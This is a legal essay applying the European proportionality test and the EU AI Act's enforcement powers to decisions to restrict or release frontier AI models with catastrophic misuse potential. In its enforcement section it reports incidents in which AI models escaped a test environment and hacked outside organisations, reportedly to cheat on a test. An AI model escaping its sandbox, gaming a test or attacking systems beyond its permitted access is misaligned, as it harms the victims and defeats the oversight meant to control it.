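# The European proportionality test applied to the release of AI models with catastrophic misuse potential

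## What is the European proportionality test, and what would it be applied to?

European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a state may limit a person's right. Such a limit, called an interference, is lawful if the state can justify it. Judges assess the justification in four stages, asking in order whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it contributes to that aim (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would serve the aim equally well (necessity), and whether the gain outweighs the harm to the right (balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense). A measure that fails on suitability or necessity is already disproportionate, so the judge does not go on to balancing (Stone Sweet and Mathews, *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, 2008).

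Judges developed the proportionality test in cases about shop licences, farming bans and seized books. Governments and AI companies now face a similar decision about whether to release, restrict or withhold an AI model that could help someone cause mass harm. The test may not fit this decision, because judges designed it for acts of the state against identifiable people, whereas the misuse of an AI model is an uncertain danger spread over everyone.

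### A pharmacy in Traunreut

In July 1956 a pharmacist identified in court records as Karl-Heinz R. asked the government of Upper Bavaria for permission to open a pharmacy in Traunreut. He had been licensed since 1940, had left the Soviet occupation zone in 1955, and was working in someone else's shop. Besides professional qualifications, the Bavarian Pharmacies Act required that a new pharmacy be in the public interest, have a secure economic basis, and not damage neighbouring pharmacies so badly that they could no longer run properly.

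The officials refused to allow a second pharmacy in Traunreut because it had only about 6,000 people, and they thought each pharmacy needed at least 7,000 to 8,000. They said a second one would take about 40 per cent of the first one's sales, and that experience showed struggling pharmacists were more willing to hand out medicines without a prescription. The pharmacist complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, relying on Article 12 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protects the free choice of an occupation. The court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958) is still the standard illustration of the test. The judges supplied material for each of the four headings lawyers use today, though they did not organise their reasons under those headings.

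Bavaria easily met the requirement of a legitimate aim. Nobody disputed that public health can justify limits on individual freedom, or that it depends on an orderly supply of medicines. The judges suspected that the law was also meant to protect established pharmacists from competition, and held that this aim could never justify keeping a newcomer out. But they assumed in Bavaria's favour that its legislators had health in mind.

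Suitability was harder, because Bavaria's case rested on a chain of predictions. Bavaria argued that without a limit, pharmacies would multiply and crowd into the cities. Competition would leave many of them too poor to keep stocks, check goods and employ qualified staff, and their owners would start to neglect these duties. The larger number of pharmacies, with their advertising, would also encourage people to take too many pills. The Federal Constitutional Court heard experts and examined each prediction in turn. Switzerland let pharmacists open where they liked, and the head of its public health office persuaded the judges that this had not harmed health. The American military government had introduced the same freedom in Bavaria after the war, and 436 new pharmacies had opened in addition to the existing 768. The judges attributed that increase to a wartime backlog, an influx of refugees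 and an economic boom, and noted that applications had clearly fallen in the last two years of the free period. They also expected the cost of opening a pharmacy, at least 50,000 marks, to deter reckless applicants.

The court also found that Bavaria's practice was inconsistent with its theory. Officials checked whether a pharmacy could cover its costs only when someone founded a new one, never when an owner sold or bequeathed an existing one. They had also suggested that the complainant take over an existing country pharmacy with lower sales than the one he was planning. The court concluded that Bavaria had not shown the danger to be real. This finding fits more than one stage of the test, since a rule against a danger that does not exist neither contributes to its aim nor is needed.

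The judges went further on necessity than they had to and asked what else Bavaria could have done if the danger were real. Factories now made most medicines, but no statute subjected manufacturers to the checks of reliability and expertise that every pharmacist faced. Legislators could supervise production, restrict advertising, reserve the sale of medicines to pharmacies, stop one person from owning several pharmacies, and leave careless pharmacists to the profession's disciplinary courts. They could also relax the stocking and checking duties that made small pharmacies expensive to run. These measures would regulate how pharmacists work without stopping a qualified person from becoming an independent pharmacist. The court held that legislators may move to a harsher kind of measure only if they can show it is highly probable that the milder kind cannot control the danger.

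The judges said that federal and state legislators count as one in relation to the citizen, so Bavaria could not defend itself by arguing that only the federal parliament could pass some of these laws. They also rejected the objection that a court should leave the choice to parliament because it cannot know whether an equally effective alternative exists. They reasoned that legislators who may choose freely among effective measures will tend to choose the harshest because it is so effective, and the right would then protect nobody. The court still gave considerable weight to the legislators' own assessment of the facts and would accept it unless the evidence undermined it.

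For the last part of the test, the balance, the Federal Constitutional Court required stronger justification for more serious interferences. Rules on how people practise an occupation need only rest on reasonable considerations of the common good. Training requirements must not be out of proportion to the proper exercise of the occupation. A condition that applicants cannot influence, such as the number of pharmacies already in town, is the most serious interference, and it weighs more heavily the longer someone has trained. In general, only "provable or highly probable serious risks to an extremely important community interest" can justify it. The seriousness of the interference therefore determined in advance how much proof the state had to provide, and Bavaria had not provided enough. On 11 June 1958 the court declared the provision void and quashed the refusals.

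German lawyers call this graded scheme the *Stufentheorie*, or theory of steps. The state sometimes wins under it. In *Lochner Abroad*, the American constitutional scholar Currie (1989) reviewed three decades of the same court's later decisions. The court struck down a rule that licensed taxis only in cases of special need and a ban on health foods that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. It upheld a ban on baking at night, a retirement age for midwives, and a rule that a pharmacist may own only one shop.

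### From Prussian police law to Luxembourg, Strasbourg and London

The idea is much older than the German constitution. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace it to writers on police law in late eighteenth-century Germany, when "police" meant nearly everything the state did to promote welfare, morals and safety. The jurist Günther Heinrich von Berg held that the first law of the subject was that "the police power may go no farther than its own goals require". His contemporary Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who saw the state as the product of a contract among its citizens, added a weighing of harms that favoured freedom, in which the harm a restriction averted had to be much greater than the harm it did. In the late nineteenth century the administrative courts, above all the Prussian high court, turned such principles into law that a citizen could invoke against a police order.

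The Federal Constitutional Court extended the test from police orders to statutes in the 1950s. As Currie points out, the Basic Law does not mention proportionality. The judges wavered about its source, finding it first in the individual rights and later in the principle of the rule of law.

Other courts copied the test from Germany. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets European Union law, adopted it as an unwritten general principle. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg did the same. That court hears complaints against member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger. British judges took the test from European law. It let them examine decisions much more closely than their older standard, under which they could set aside a decision only if no rational official could have made it. The UK Supreme Court now uses a four-part version,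 which it set out in the sanctions case *Bank Mellat* (2013).

Stone Sweet and Mathews stress that judges chose the test themselves and that it enlarged their power over policy. They also warn that, although the test puts the questions in order and makes judges defend their answers in public, it does not supply the answers, including how much a given right weighs against a given public good. Robert Alexy, the German theorist whose work dominates the field, concedes this, although he later expressed the balancing stage as a weight formula.

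Two European texts now give the test a written basis. One is Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, which applies to limits on any Charter right. A limit must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and must genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the Union recognises or protect the rights of others. This second set of conditions contains all four stages of the test in somewhat compressed form. The requirements of a legal basis and respect for the essence are additional to the test. The protection of the essence has a German model, which has mattered little in practice because, on Currie's account, the proportionality test is stricter and usually decides the case first.

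Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court applies, protect private and family life, religion, expression, and assembly and association. States may restrict these rights only on a legal basis, for an aim listed in the relevant article, and to the extent "necessary in a democratic society". The court interprets "necessary" as less strict than "indispensable" but stricter than "desirable". It looks for a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and a restriction proportionate to the aim.

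### How strictly the courts apply it

Courts divide the test into stages differently. Stone Sweet and Mathews note that the EU and Strasbourg courts normally use three stages and leave out the question of whether the aim is legitimate. The German decisions that Currie summarises also name three, but consider the aim as part of suitability. The number of stages matters little, but judges also differ in how strictly they apply each one, and those differences are large enough to decide cases.

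German constitutional judges take every stage of the test seriously, including the last, and they examine the facts for themselves at least where the interference is grave. One comparison is the Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa* after the trade federation that brought the case. In 1988 the Council of the European Communities, where national ministers legislate, banned certain hormones in livestock farming. Makers and sellers of veterinary medicines argued that the ban could not achieve its aims, because it was unenforceable and would create a dangerous black market; that it was unnecessary, because information and advice would calm consumers' fears; and that it cost traders far more than the public gained.

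The judges set out the full test. A ban must be appropriate and necessary to a legitimate objective, the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. They then applied a looser standard because agricultural policy calls for political choices, which the treaties leave to the legislature. A court may therefore annul such a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Under this standard, the judges quickly rejected the three objections. They reasoned that other methods of control existed, that a partial ban might not have stopped a black market either, and that the Council was entitled to think labels and leaflets would not be enough. They dealt with the balancing stage in one sentence, holding that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some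 traders.

The 1990 hormones case differs most clearly from the 1958 pharmacy case in its treatment of evidence. Doubt about the danger had counted against the state in 1958, but the Court of Justice let the legislature act despite such doubt. The traders said that science had shown the five hormones at issue to be safe, and the Court saw no need to order an inquiry into that. National authorities had judged the risks differently. Given this disagreement, the Council could choose prohibition and respond to the worries of the European Parliament and consumer groups.

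The Luxembourg court reviews some measures more strictly than it did in *Fedesa*. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store data on practically all their customers' communications. It reviewed the directive strictly because the interference with privacy was so serious. Even then, the court stopped once it found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary, and did not weigh the directive's total benefit against its total harm. The court often gives balancing only a sentence, merges it into the necessity test or leaves it out.

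The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has its own form of deference. It allows states a margin of appreciation, a zone in which it accepts their judgement while keeping the final say. It relied on this in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had brought out *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a frank chapter on sex. In 1971 the police seized copies, and magistrates fined him under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. The court declared that freedom of expression covers ideas that offend and shock, but found no violation. It reasoned that Europe had no common view of morals, and that national authorities know their own society and are better placed to say what it needs. Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most other member states. The court answered that each state may make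 its own assessment, although very similar evidence from Switzerland had helped the Bavarian pharmacist a great deal.

The margin is wide on morals, where European states differ, and narrower on political speech. Strasbourg judges also weigh more loosely than German ones. They tend to consider the aim, the severity of the penalty, the available alternatives and the quality of the national procedure together. For them a milder alternative is usually one factor among several, whereas a German court would reject the measure on that ground alone. The same measure could therefore fail in the German court and survive in Luxembourg or Strasbourg. How judges classify a restriction on AI may matter as much as its content. They would probably be lenient if they saw a ban on releasing a model as regulation of a product market, and would probably examine it more closely if they saw it as a limit on publishing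 research.

### Release decisions and catastrophic misuse

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can leave the frontier within a year because better ones arrive. A release decision is a choice to publish, limit, delay or withhold such a model, or to withdraw one that people already use. Either the developer or a government can make this decision, but only a government's order is an interference of the kind that the pharmacist complained of. In EU law, such an order could restrict the developer's freedom to conduct a business and perhaps its freedom of expression. It could also restrict outside scientists' freedom of research.

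A developer can choose from several levels of access between no release and full release. It can keep the model for its own staff. It can open it to a few vetted customers or testers, and add more as it learns how they use it. It can sell access to the public while running the model on its own computers, with safeguards that make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and checking users' identities. It can offer the public a version without the most dangerous abilities and reserve the complete one for approved users. Or it can release the model as an open-weight model, which means publishing the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it.

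At the necessity stage, these steps are the less restrictive alternatives, like the milder pharmacy laws the German court listed. Someone who wants to withhold a model altogether has to explain why vetted or monitored access would not protect people as well. The steps also differ in whether a mistake can be corrected later. If Bavaria had licensed too many pharmacies, its legislators could have tightened the rules, and a developer that runs the model itself can add a safeguard, exclude a customer or shut the service down. Once strangers hold copies of the parameters, the developer can do none of this, and a skilled user can train the refusals away.

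Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a mass scale. Biological misuse means using a model to help make or spread a disease or toxin that could kill very many people. Cyber misuse means using a model to break into or disable systems that whole populations depend on, such as power grids, hospitals or payment networks. The definition excludes accidents and harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because nobody intended them, and everyday fraud and harassment, which are more common but too small in scale. Few people would commit catastrophic misuse, and usually nobody can identify them in advance, so a restriction on release mainly burdens developers, researchers and customers who intend no harm.

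## Whose decision does the test examine, and who could apply it in time?

European courts apply the proportionality test to acts of public authorities, but companies make most release decisions. Anyone applying the test to a frontier model's release must therefore first say whose decision they are examining.

When a government bars a model or limits who may use it, as the US government did in June 2026 with two models from the American developer Anthropic, testing that restriction is ordinary work for a court. The developer and its users hold the rights, public safety is the aim, and the state has to justify the restriction. Testing a release reverses these roles. Whoever releases the model has to justify doing so, the model's benefits become the aim, and the people an attacker might kill bear the risk. European courts have no established procedure for testing a release.

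The choice of which decision to test matters most when the evidence is poor. On the strict German approach, doubt about a danger counts against a restriction, so the model is released. If the release is what needs justifying, the same doubt prevents it. Two people could therefore apply the four stages honestly to the same model and reach opposite results because they were testing different decisions.

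### The rights that a restriction touches

Article 16 of the EU Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business. A provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, would rely on this article first, but the argument is probably weak. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule that required a pay-television company with exclusive football rights to let other broadcasters show short news extracts and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. The Court said that public authorities may limit business freedom in a broad range of ways in the public interest. A ban on a whole product is harsher than the loss of a fee, but a provider with only Article 16 to rely on should still expect something like the lenient review of the 1990 hormones case.

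Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority". Users could argue that a ban cuts them off from a source of information, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's parameters is a form of expression. The Court of Justice has not settled either point. Both arguments are stronger against a total ban than against a rule requiring users to prove their identity.

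Article 13 protects scientific research and academic freedom. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court of Justice found that a Hungarian law breached Articles 13 and 16, among other rules. The law let universities from outside Europe operate only if Hungary had a treaty with their home state and they also taught in that state, and it had driven most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest. A ban on open-weight models would affect scientists in a similar way, because some research requires the model's parameters, which a paid service does not supply.

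Users and scientists would still find it hard to bring a case. Anyone who challenges an EU decision addressed to somebody else has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), this has meant that the decision must single them out almost as if it named them. The German clementine importer in that case failed because anyone could take up his trade, and chatbot users would face the same objection. The provider would usually be the only party able to sue, and it would raise its users' rights when they helped its own case.

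### How far fundamental rights bind companies

Under Article 51, the Charter applies to the EU's institutions, and to the member states when they implement EU law. The article does not mention companies, but the Court of Justice has applied a few Charter rights directly between private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), a German Protestant charity had advertised a job for church members only. The court held that an unsuccessful applicant could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against the charity. In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the court refused to give the same effect to workers' right to information and consultation, because the article containing that right depends on further legislation for its content.

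To test a release in this way, a claimant would have to rely on the rights to life and physical integrity in Articles 2 and 3. Their wording is unconditional, so the reasoning in *Egenberger* could in theory extend to them, but the Court of Justice has not yet extended it. A claimant would also have to show that the developer, and not just the attacker who used the model, violated the right. When private people endanger others, European courts usually ask whether the state has met its positive obligation to protect those at risk.

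German courts apply basic rights to companies less directly. In the *Lüth* judgment (1958), the Federal Constitutional Court held that civil courts must interpret ordinary private law in the light of the basic rights. In 2018 it applied this principle to the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums across Germany, and held that an organiser who opens large events to the general public needs an objective reason to exclude someone. A customer might use this argument against an AI company that had shut them out of a service open to everyone else. It would not help someone who wanted the company to publish a model it had never offered.

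For the same reason, a company's voluntary decision to withhold a model is not an interference. Users have no Charter right to a product that its owner does not wish to supply, and the owner's business freedom includes the freedom not to supply it. A company might still want to apply the test's four stages before withholding a model, but the law does not require it to.

The position is less clear when officials pressure a company. If they hint at a ban and the company then withdraws its model, the company has not acted freely, but there may be no decision for a court to annul.

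### The AI Act's route to a restriction

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, intervene, but it does not require developers to get a licence before they release a model. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which alone may enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The provider is the first to decide how to balance a model's safety against its usefulness. Article 55, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Article 55 does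 not specify how much risk may remain, so providers make that judgment, usually with the help of the Code of Practice, which they may use to show that they comply.

The AI Office can then check that judgement. Under Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it may evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it must give reasons when it asks for access to the model.

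In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allow it, when it evaluates a model, to request access to the model's parameters, the computers that run it and everything the provider's own employees can access. An evaluation therefore interferes with the provider's business secrets, and the rules limit it in the language of the test by requiring that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked in its comments on the draft for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models' security. The security request goes beyond self-interest, since a thief could steal any additional copy of a dangerous model.

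The power to restrict a model is in Article 93 of the European Commission's consolidated text. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with the documentation duties that apply to all general-purpose models, take measures to mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A court would therefore probably treat the request as a binding decision that the provider can challenge.

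"Appropriate" and "necessary" are the usual EU terms for the second and third stages of the test. Article 93 does not mention balancing, but a court could still require it because the Commission has to respect the Charter.

Oddly, however, Article 93 attaches a condition to mitigation that it does not attach to withdrawal or recall, which are far harsher. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sensibly describes the Act's powers to ask for information, evaluate and order measures as a sequence designed to escalate, but Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to try mitigation before a recall. A court would have to derive that requirement from the word "necessary".

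The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. The dialogue is optional, but it is the obvious place to look for a milder solution. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

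An AI provider that settles early will give up much of the protection of the necessity stage if judges follow *Alrosa* (2010). In that case, the diamond producer De Beers had promised the Commission that it would stop buying rough diamonds from a Russian competitor, and the competitor complained that this went too far. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to look for milder solutions that the parties had not offered. It added that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may exceed what the Commission could have imposed.

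### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. These categories cover most of what catastrophic misuse means here.

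The first cases, though, concern models that attacked other organisations without anyone telling them to. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, before it could compel them to do anything, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

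The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

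On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Act gave the Commission any means to deal with such incidents. He said it did, and that in extreme cases the Commission could limit a model's availability, take it off the market or "even recall" it. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to both companies' newest models and was testing them.

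In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). By 6 December it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal proceedings, the first under these rules, could open in December but might slip into January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). None of these reports mentions an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

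The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The responsible commissioner gave slightly higher figures in a reply to the European Parliament, with more than 40 people in the AI safety unit out of more than 140 in the whole office (summarised by Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office is recruiting, and it can call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. Its job has also grown, because an amendment of July 2026 made it the only supervisor of AI products built on their provider's own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

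Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the rules apply to a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company uses only internally may still be covered, and points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The dispute also matters for misuse, because if the Act applied only once a model was on the market, the AI Office would gain its powers over an open-weight model only when they were no longer useful.

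### Companies as judges of their own releases

One objection to trusting the provider with the first judgement, as the Act does, is that the provider has a stake in the result. Judges gain nothing from the outcome of a case, but a developer earns money from a release, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. On this view, a company that weighs other people's safety against its own profit is not doing what a court does, even if it follows the same four stages exactly.

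Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*. They start from the premise that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty. They show that the draft AI Act spread value judgements, such as how to balance conflicting values and how much risk to accept, among different actors, and warn that the results could lack democratic legitimacy. They were writing about the rules for high-risk applications such as automated decisions about people, before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. But Article 55 follows the same pattern, because the provider assesses its own risks and decides what to do about them.

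Police officers and ministers are not neutral, yet they must consider proportionality before a judge sees the case. The objection therefore fails if it means that only a neutral body may use the test. EU law sometimes requires companies to do similar weighing. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The Court of Justice held that search engines must consider such requests and weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information. The company's economic interest alone, it added, could not justify the interference with his privacy. A developer could adopt the same rule by counting a model's benefits to patients or programmers and excluding its own earnings from the model.

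That arrangement was tolerable because a person who disagreed with Google's answer could go to a data protection authority or a court, which could overrule it. Releasing a model harms no identifiable person at the time, so there is usually nobody to bring an appeal, and the company's own weighing of the interests stands unless the AI Office looks into it.

Companies can imitate some of this outside control by dividing the work among their own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four separate responsibilities that the code has providers allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. This should make it harder for a product team to approve its own release. But all four groups work for the same company, whose management wants to sell the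 model.

Self-interest can also lead a developer to withhold a model. A developer that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the parameters secret and may present this secrecy as caution. An outside reviewer therefore has to examine a developer's reasons for withholding a model as sceptically as its reasons for releasing one.

### Whether a court can act before a release becomes irreversible

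Reviewers also have to be quick. A provider that wants to challenge a restriction sues the Commission in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg. Suing does not suspend the restriction, so a provider that wants it suspended has to ask the court's president for interim relief. The provider must show that its case is arguable, that it risks serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that the balance of interests favours it. Lost revenue seldom counts as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it.

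Past cases show how long a court challenge can take. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed, for fear that bacteria would become resistant. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued in January 1999. The court's president refused to suspend the ban that June, reasoning that public health came before economic interests, and the court dismissed the case only in September 2002. The court moved faster when ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its classification under the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms in November 2023, and gave judgment after eight months. But even eight months is most of the time a model is likely to stay at the frontier.

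A dispute with Amazon comes closest to the problem of open weights, because it concerned information that nobody could take back once it was published. EU law required Amazon to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its shop, and Amazon said this would reveal business secrets to its competitors. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended the requirement. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but found that the public interest in applying the law without years of delay outweighed that harm.

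A provider that wanted to publish a model's parameters in spite of a ban would be in a weaker position than Amazon. An interim order must not make the final judgment pointless, and suspending the ban would do that, since the parameters would be on thousands of computers by the time the judges decided. The ban would therefore almost certainly stay in force, and the provider might win only after people had lost interest in the model. If the provider instead ran the model on its own computers, the court could allow access for a time, perhaps with conditions, and stop it later.

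So the courts can review a restriction, but they are slow and tend to favour caution. A release without any restriction is much harder for them to stop, because there is no public decision to annul. The Commission's one tool for this situation is an order for urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, it may issue such an order before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

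That second condition could be a problem, because a provider might do all the testing and mitigation that Article 55 requires and still have a dangerous model. The Commission would then have no breach to point to. It could use Article 93 instead, but it would normally have to hear the provider before imposing a measure. The provider might also challenge the emergency power itself. Article 93 does not mention interim orders, and the Commission introduced them in rules based on its authority to regulate the details of evaluations and fining procedures. The Charter requires any limit on a right to have a legal basis, and a judge could doubt that a procedural regulation is a sufficient basis for a ban.

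The timing also depends on what the Commission knows. Providers must notify it when a model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so it should learn that the model exists, but not necessarily how dangerous it is or on which day the company will publish it. A developer can upload a model's parameters in an afternoon, but in the Hugging Face case about five months passed between the attack and the earliest date for formal proceedings. Once proceedings begin, the Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

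Courts can act much faster when a case suits them. In May 2019, four days before the European election, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore the page of a small far-right party that it had blocked. The judges asked whether it would be worse to wrongly leave the party without its page until the vote or to wrongly make Facebook host it for a few days. They left open how far basic rights bind a company like Facebook. Applied to open weights, the same comparison of mistakes would favour a short pause, since a delay would last weeks and a mistaken release is permanent. But the party was a named claimant, and it could point to a fixed date on which the harm would become final. A person who fears an attack with an AI-designed virus shares that danger with everyone else and cannot say when, or whether, it will happen.

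## Does the measure pursue a proper aim, and does it help achieve it?

Courts rarely strike down a measure at the first stage of the test, because a government can nearly always name a proper aim. The aim still matters because judges assess the measure against it at every later stage, and a restriction on an AI model can suit one aim well but be useless for another.

### Broad and narrow aims

An aim is legitimate if the law lets the state limit the right in question to pursue it. The European Convention permits aims such as public safety, health and the prevention of crime. Aims that fail are usually prejudices or private advantages. In *Bayev v Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights refused to accept the protection of morals as a reason for banning the "promotion" of homosexuality to minors. The German judges in the pharmacy case would not have let Bavaria protect established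 shops from a newcomer. Saving money is a borderline aim. In *Hartlauer* (2009), a case about Austrian dental clinics, the European Court of Justice accepted that a state may control the costs of its health insurance, but only where this helps to protect health.

A government that restricts an AI model to prevent catastrophic misuse would pass this stage easily. Its aim covers public safety, health and the prevention of crime, and the government has a positive obligation to protect lives. A court would object only if it suspected a pretext, for example if the government had called a foreign model dangerous to shield domestic developers from competition.

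An aim stated this broadly can let a government pass every stage of the test without producing any evidence about the model. If the aim is "to protect the public from catastrophic misuse of AI", almost any restriction contributes something to it. No milder measure would achieve it quite as well as an outright ban, because a ban always removes a little more risk than conditions on use. And almost any loss to users looks small compared with mass death.

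Now suppose the aim is "to stop people without laboratory training from getting help from this model to produce a dangerous virus, if they cannot get the same help elsewhere". A court can ask whether the model helps untrained people much, whether other tools already help them as much, and whether blocking certain biology questions would work as well as a ban. The government may still win, but it needs evidence to answer these questions.

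British judges have given governments a reason to prefer the broad version of the aim. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions against Russia, the UK Supreme Court held that an aim of vital national importance can justify a measure less directly connected to it. This is reasonable, since people accept a lower chance of success when more is at stake. But a government can exploit it by describing its aim as grandly as possible. A court can guard against this by accepting that the aim is vital but still requiring the government to say which danger the measure is meant to reduce, and for whom.

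A government can also state its aim too narrowly. If the aim is "to keep this model off the market", only a ban will achieve it, so the test becomes circular.

### Aims that could justify a release

If the release is what needs justifying, the developer has to name an aim too. Medical benefit is the easiest to accept, although "curing disease" is as vague as "preventing catastrophe". The developer should say which researchers the model would help and what they could do with it that they cannot do now. Defensive security is also a legitimate aim. If a model can find flaws in software, programmers can use it to repair them before anyone exploits them. Attackers can use the same ability, so a release serves this aim only if defenders benefit more or sooner, which depends on who gets access first.

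Profit is not a proper aim by itself, for the reason the Court of Justice gave in Google's case. A developer could argue, as in the case of Austria's insurance costs, that its revenue pays for something the law values, such as safety research. It would then have to show that the money from this release is spent on that purpose.

Keeping up with rivals is harder to classify as an aim. For a company, it mostly means profit. A government can have a genuine security interest in not depending on foreign models, but it can meet that interest with a capable domestic model that is not released to the public. A developer might also argue that if careful companies fall behind, careless ones will set the standards. Preventing that is a respectable aim, but the link between release and the aim is weak. The argument depends on this company being more careful than its rivals, sales keeping it ahead and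 others copying its caution. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected a very similar chain of predictions about pharmacies.

### Suitability and the Austrian dental clinics

A measure can be suitable without fully achieving its aim, so most measures pass this stage as well. The judges in *Shvidler* quoted Lord Sumption, who had asked in an earlier case whether a measure is "capable of contributing systematically to the desired objective" or affects it only arbitrarily.

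The Court of Justice treats a national restriction as suitable only if the state pursues the aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". In 2008 it faulted Italy for banning advertisements for cosmetic surgery on national television while allowing them on local channels.

*Hartlauer* is the fullest example. A company established in Germany wanted to open dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, in Upper Austria. Austrian law required a permit, which officials could grant only if the clinic was needed. Vienna refused in 2001 because it already had a dentist for every 2,207 inhabitants, and Upper Austria refused in 2006 after looking at waiting times. Austria argued that new clinics would take patients away from dentists under contract with the public insurers, so people in some places might lose access to those dentists, and that more dentists would mean more treatment for the insurers to pay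 for.

The Court of Justice accepted both aims and agreed that a permit system could serve them. But group dental practices needed no permit, whatever their size. They offered the same services as clinics, with similar numbers of dentists, and patients often could not tell the two apart. If clinics endangered the health system, group practices did too. Austria was therefore not pursuing its aims consistently, and the permit rule was unsuitable.

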